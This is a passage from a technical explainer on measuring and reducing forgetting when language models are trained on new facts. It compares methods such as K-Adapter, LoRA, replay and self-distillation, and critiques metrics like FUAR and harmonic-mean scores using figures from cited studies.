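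If the limit δ is very small, the model can't learn the changed facts, and if it is very large, the model forgets almost everything else. Zhu and colleagues changed 32 facts in BERT-Base after it had learned to answer 50.5% of T-REx, a collection of 34,039 facts. When they trained only the last layer with no limit, the model got 82.5% of the changed facts right but only 1.1% of the others. A well-chosen limit lowered accuracy on the changed facts by about 5 points, to 77.8%, and raised accuracy on the others by about 42 points, to 43.4%.

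### Why one result per method says little

Old and new facts share the same weights, so larger steps and longer training tend to increase both learning and forgetting. The two don't rise in proportion, because forgetting can continue after the model has learned every new fact, as it did with the real products in OLMo 2.

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They trained T5, a model with 737 million parameters, on about 22,000 news articles, using both ordinary training and K-Adapter, the added module from the ranking benchmark. They then tested the model on new facts from the news and on old facts that should never change, such as birthplaces. The changes below are in percentage points of accuracy.

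| Method | Learning rate | Gain on new facts | Loss on old facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00001 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary training | 0.0001 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary training | 0.0005 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary training | 0.001 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| K-Adapter | 0.0001 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| K-Adapter | 0.001 | 10.7 | 7.7 |

The full table supports the conclusion that K-Adapter forgets less than ordinary training. Comparing K-Adapter at only the highest rate with ordinary training at only the lowest would show the reverse, with K-Adapter forgetting 7.7 points and ordinary training 5.0.

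The number of training steps is also a poor guide to forgetting, because repeating the same text seems to matter more. Ordinary training for four passes over all 221,779 articles took 25,000 steps and lowered accuracy on the old facts from 24.2% to 12.9%. Eight passes over a tenth of the articles lowered it to 11.9% in only 5,000 steps, and eight passes over half of that tenth lowered it to 9.7% in 2,500 steps.

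Some of the forgetting that a high learning rate causes may be temporary. In the biography experiments of Palit and colleagues, higher rates deepened the initial collapse in recall of old facts, but recall later partly recovered.

### Forgetting at equal learning

A better way to compare methods is to run each one at several settings and plot forgetting against acquisition, which shows how much each method forgets for the same amount of learning. In the table above, K-Adapter gained 6.0 points on new facts at its lower learning rate and lost 4.2 on old ones. Linear interpolation between the results for ordinary training at its two lowest learning rates suggests that it would lose about 6.4 points for the same gain. K-Adapter therefore forgot about a third less.

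The checkpoints of a single run also form a curve. Palit and colleagues used such a curve to check whether removing the top direction from each weight update does more than undo some of the training. For each edited checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, they found when ordinary training first reached the same accuracy on the new facts about products.

| New facts recalled | Old facts recalled, ordinary training | Old facts recalled, top direction removed |
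|---|---|---|
| 21% | 81% | 88% |
| 34% | 73% | 88% |
| 66% | 72% | 79% |

At each level of new-fact learning, the edited model recalled 7 to 15 points more of the old facts, so it wasn't just an earlier version of the trained model. However, the edited model with 66% of the new facts came from step 400. Ordinary training had learned all of the new facts by then, so it had reached 66% in less time.

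Acquisition is best measured on rewordings here, since most methods succeed on nearly all training prompts.

### Methods that no other method dominates

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Checking for dominance doesn't require deciding how many old facts a new one is worth. Yang and colleagues switched from training on one fact at a time to cycling through all of them. With AdaLoRA on Llama 3 8B, the switch raised success on zsRE and raised the general score from 44.8% to 49.9%, so cycling dominates on these two measures. On CounterFact, it raised success from 8.4% to 96.3% but lowered the general score from 49.9% to 39.3%, so neither procedure dominates.

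*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) compared eight methods in six settings, combining three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters with two subjects, engineering and biomedicine. In each setting, a model was trained on 9,600 questions with answers and then tested on 512 reworded questions about facts it had been taught.

Acquisition, A, is the rise in the share of right answers, in percentage points. An answer counted as right if at least two of three other language models judged it right. Forgetting, F, is the average fall in score on five general tests, with any improvement counted as zero. F therefore measures lost ability rather than lost facts. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average MMLU score by only 0.4 points but lowered the score for following instructions by 45 points, as typical replies on that test shrank from 190 words to 20.

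Shi and colleagues propose a method, also called InstructReplay, in which the original model answers 9,600 general instructions before training. During fine-tuning, half the examples in each step come from these saved answers, and a penalty applies when the model's token probabilities on them move away from the original model's. The table gives averages over the six settings for six of the eight methods.

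| Method | Acquisition (A) | Forgetting (F) | A − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.2 | 28.1 | −12.8 |
| LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 | −8.6 |
| SDFT (the model learns from its own replies) | 8.5 | 14.2 | −5.6 |
| Self-Rewrite (the original model rewrites the training answers) | 12.7 | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| RAFT (refined answers plus distillation) | 16.2 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| InstructReplay | 15.5 | 2.4 | 13.1 |

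InstructReplay dominates in 35 of 42 comparisons (seven rival methods in each of six settings). In the other seven comparisons, the rival method learned at most 3.1 points more but forgot at least 2.3 points more.

This comparison shows only one trade-off between learning and forgetting for each method, because every run used 300 steps at one learning rate. A longer LoRA run might have learned more and forgotten more. Shi and colleagues tuned InstructReplay's penalty on two of the six settings, and acknowledge that they did not determine how well the other methods would do if they were tuned too. The results don't prove that InstructReplay would do best at every level of learning, but tuning would not easily explain how much less it forgets.

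Time can be a third measure. On the biomedical data, InstructReplay took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model and RAFT took at least 4.8. Ordinary fine-tuning is presumably faster than both, since it processes half as many examples per step as InstructReplay. If so, InstructReplay no longer dominates ordinary fine-tuning when time is included. A method avoids being dominated by another if it does better on even one measure, so a comparison with many measures often has no clear winner.

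### Single scores

Many papers combine their measures into one number. In knowledge editing, the usual choice is the harmonic mean of the efficacy score E, the paraphrase score P and the neighbourhood score N:

H = 3 / (1/E + 1/P + 1/N).

Zhu and colleagues used the ordinary average of accuracy on changed and unchanged facts instead. The choice of average matters for two of their methods. Both train the last layer of BERT-Base with a limit on the weights, but one trains on only the 32 changed facts and the other on a mixture of changed and unchanged facts.

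| Score | Changed facts only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on changed facts | 77.84% | 74.31% |
| Accuracy on unchanged facts | 43.40% | 46.47% |
| Ordinary average | **60.62** | 60.39 |
| Harmonic mean | 55.73 | **57.18** |
| Right answers among all 34,039 facts | 14,784 | **15,827** |

Training on the changed facts only gives a higher ordinary average, while the mixture gives a higher harmonic mean and more right answers. The average gives the 32 changed facts as much weight as the 34,007 others, so getting about one more changed fact right outweighs getting more than 1,000 more unchanged facts wrong. The difference of 0.23 in the average is also too small to mean much, since the standard error of the accuracy on changed facts was about 2 points in similar runs without a limit.

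A model also gets a higher average if it knew more of the facts at the start. FaE, which combines BERT with a memory of triples, has the highest score in the study, 66.19. It began with 60.4% of the facts right, compared with 50.5% for BERT-Base. This difference accounts for 4.9 of the 5.6 points between their scores.

Jang, Ye and colleagues introduced FUAR, short for "forgotten / (updated + acquired) ratio". For a single update it is

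FUAR = loss on old facts / (gain on changed facts + gain on new facts),

where any negative loss or gain counts as zero. Lower is better, and a model that gains nothing gets the worst possible result. In their main experiment, ordinary training lost 11.3 points on old facts and gained 8.6 on changed facts and about 1.9 on new ones, so its FUAR was 1.08.

"Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models" describes FUAR as the number of old facts a model forgets for each fact it gains, but the formula uses percentages from test sets of very different sizes: 17,474 old facts, 924 changed facts and 797 new ones. Counted as facts, ordinary training lost a net 1,971 old facts and gained 94 changed or new ones, or about 21 lost for each one gained. Equal changes in accuracy don't give a ratio of 1 either, because the formula adds the gains on changed and new facts. If accuracy fell by 10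 points on old facts and rose by 10 points on each of the other two sets, FUAR would be 10/20, or 0.5.

A ratio also doesn't measure how much the model learned. K-Adapter's FUAR was 0.70 at the lower learning rate and 0.72 at the higher one, although it learned 77% more at the higher rate. A method that learned one fact and forgot none would get the best possible score, 0, and would rank above a method that learned a thousand and forgot one.

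### Rates and counts

An update can have high success and retention rates and still lose more facts than it gains. Suppose a model knows a million facts, and an update successfully stores 99% of 1,000 new facts while preserving 99.5% of the old ones. The harmonic mean of the two rates is 99.2%, but the model gains 990 facts and loses 5,000. FUAR calculated from the percentages would be 0.5/99, or 0.005, while the ratio of facts lost to facts gained is about 5.

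The model would have to keep at least 99.901% of its old facts to break even. Confirming that rate requires a retain set of about 3,000 facts.

The same rates would describe a much better update if it contained 100,000 facts, because it would gain 99,000 and lose 5,000. A paper should therefore report the number of target facts and an estimate of how many old facts are at risk.

Counting learned and lost facts gives each one the same weight, though facts are rarely equally valuable. The update with 1,000 facts might still be worthwhile if users asked about each new fact more than five times as often as about each lost one. A developer with records of real questions could weight the facts by how often users ask about them.

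### How the weighting decides the winner

Shi and colleagues' main score, A − F, treats a point of acquisition and a point of forgetting as equally important. An untouched model scores 0, and ordinary fine-tuning scored below 0 in all six settings, so by this measure it was worse than no update at all. A developer who needs the new facts may weigh them more heavily. Shi and colleagues therefore also tested

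S_β = A − β × F,

where β is the importance of forgetting relative to acquisition. InstructReplay beat all seven rivals in every setting as long as β was above 0.31. The limit comes from engineering questions on Qwen3, where RAFT learned 10.74 points and forgot 3.94, while InstructReplay learned 9.96 and forgot 1.40. The two methods tie when

β = (10.74 − 9.96) / (3.94 − 1.40) = 0.31.

Below that value, RAFT wins in this setting because it learned slightly more.

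The weighting matters more when comparing LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning, because it changes which method scores higher. LoRA has the better average score when β is 1 (−8.6 against −12.8). But it learned 10.1 points less and forgot 14.4 points less, so ordinary fine-tuning scores higher when β is below 0.70. Ordinary fine-tuning also forgets less per point learned (1.8 points against LoRA's 2.7).

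A robust ranking should also hold when the test questions change. InstructReplay's lead over its strongest rival was statistically clear in the three biomedical settings. In the three engineering settings, the confidence intervals for its lead included zero, although the order of the methods was the same across repeated training runs.

The acquisition score, A, subtracts losses from gains, so it can hide forgetting. With SmolLM3 on engineering questions, InstructReplay turned 59 answers from unconfirmed to confirmed and 30 from confirmed to unconfirmed. The net gain of 29 out of 512 gives an A of 5.7.

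### What improves the trade-off

#### LoRA and other added parameters

Models trained with LoRA usually forget less than fully fine-tuned models, but often because they learn less. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, they forgot about half as much as fully fine-tuned models and learned about a third as much. When both methods learn the same amount, comparisons give mixed results. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, the model trained with LoRA forgot almost as many exam answers as the fully fine-tuned one.

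*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference. It compares F1 scores on NaturalQuestions, a set of general factual questions, after each method has learned the same amount of new knowledge. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, the paper's own method. These are relative falls, so a score of 40 would drop to 4.4, 11.6 and 35.6 respectively.

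Sparse memory finetuning uses a model with memory layers, which contain many slots but use only a few for each input. It updates only the slots that the new facts activate strongly relative to the original training text. Most existing models lack these layers, so *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models. It reports fast learning with little forgetting on quiz questions, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged performance on maths problems. It also reports that the best rule for choosing slots depends on the task.

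Added parameters don't protect old facts in every experiment. K-Adapter was among the best methods in the study by Jang, Ye and colleagues, but it lost nearly all of the retain set in Cheng and colleagues' ranking benchmark. The experiments used different models, training data and tests. Jang, Ye and colleagues also changed the adapter's design and trained part of the original model. Their LoRA runs also trained part of the original model, updating 403 million of 738 million parameters, so their good results for LoRA may not apply to its usual form.

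#### Replay

Developers often don't have a model's original training data, but they can have the model generate text and then train it on that text to preserve what it knows. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) report in *Forgetting in Language Models* that this self-generated replay nearly eliminates forgetting unless the model is close to its capacity. In one experiment, they trained a small model on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. A model that had trained for too long and was near its capacity could learn more only by losing old knowledge.

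They also found that low learning rates reduce forgetting but require many more steps. Replay let them use a high learning rate without the usual forgetting, so the model learned better, forgot less and needed fewer steps, although generating and training on the replay text takes some time. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) proposes another form of generated replay, called STOC, and reports that it eliminates catastrophic forgetting.

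The choice of replay text makes a large difference. Shi and colleagues tried several kinds, and acquisition of new facts stayed almost constant across them, so the results are close to a comparison at equal learning.

| Text used to preserve old behaviour | Acquisition | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| The training answers about new facts | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Text that the original model generates without a prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 |
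| A dataset's answers to general instructions | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| The original model's answers to those instructions | 15.5 | 2.4 |

The experiment sampled its unprompted text as Marek and colleagues did, but it didn't reproduce their full method. The five general tests also resemble the replayed instructions, which include maths, code and reasoning. The table therefore shows that replay protects abilities similar to those in the replay text, but it doesn't show how many individual facts the model retains.

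Two older studies found much less benefit. Jang, Ye and colleagues mixed Wikipedia text into the news articles, which gave the worst FUAR in their main experiment, 1.74. Accuracy on old facts rose only from 12.9% to 13.9%, and accuracy on changed facts fell from 10.2% to 6.5%. The researchers argue that a few samples can't represent everything the model learned from its original training text. Old text may also contain outdated answers, so replaying it can work against the update.

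Zhu and colleagues also found that adding unchanged facts to the training data helped only sometimes. When they changed 512 facts by training one middle layer, the mixture raised accuracy on changed facts from 71.1% to 76.0% but lowered it on unchanged facts from 16.2% to 8.7%. Each step used equal numbers of changed and unchanged examples, so changed facts made up a far larger share of the training examples than of the collection. The mixture may therefore have exchanged accuracy on unchanged facts for accuracy on changed ones without improving the trade-off. Protecting popular facts helped in FACTPROP, which suggests that the choice of old facts to replay also matters.

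#### Learning from the model's own answers

In on-policy training, a model learns from text it generates during training, so the update tends to keep its output close to what it would already write. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that online reinforcement learning, an on-policy method, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They link forgetting to how far an update moves the model. Zhu and colleagues also assume this link when they limit how much the weights can change.

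Reinforcement learning needs a way to reward good answers, which developers often lack. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a reward with SDFT, a form of distillation in which the model trains on its own replies, guided by a teacher that sees an example answer. They report higher accuracy on new tasks and much less forgetting than with supervised fine-tuning, including in tests of new knowledge.

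Shi and colleagues confirmed only part of this. In their experiments, SDFT caused half as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning but also only a little over half as much learning. In the twenty-fact experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, models trained with on-policy distillation retained far more than models given supervised training on repeated statements but less than those given supervised training on varied examples, so which approach looks better can depend on the baseline.

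O'Neill and colleagues also compared fifteen combinations of data, training method and update type. Combinations that left a larger gap between reciting a fact and using it after one update tended to retain less after twenty updates (rank correlation −0.68). The type of training data may cause both the gap and the lower retention, but the result shows that better learning doesn't always come with more forgetting.
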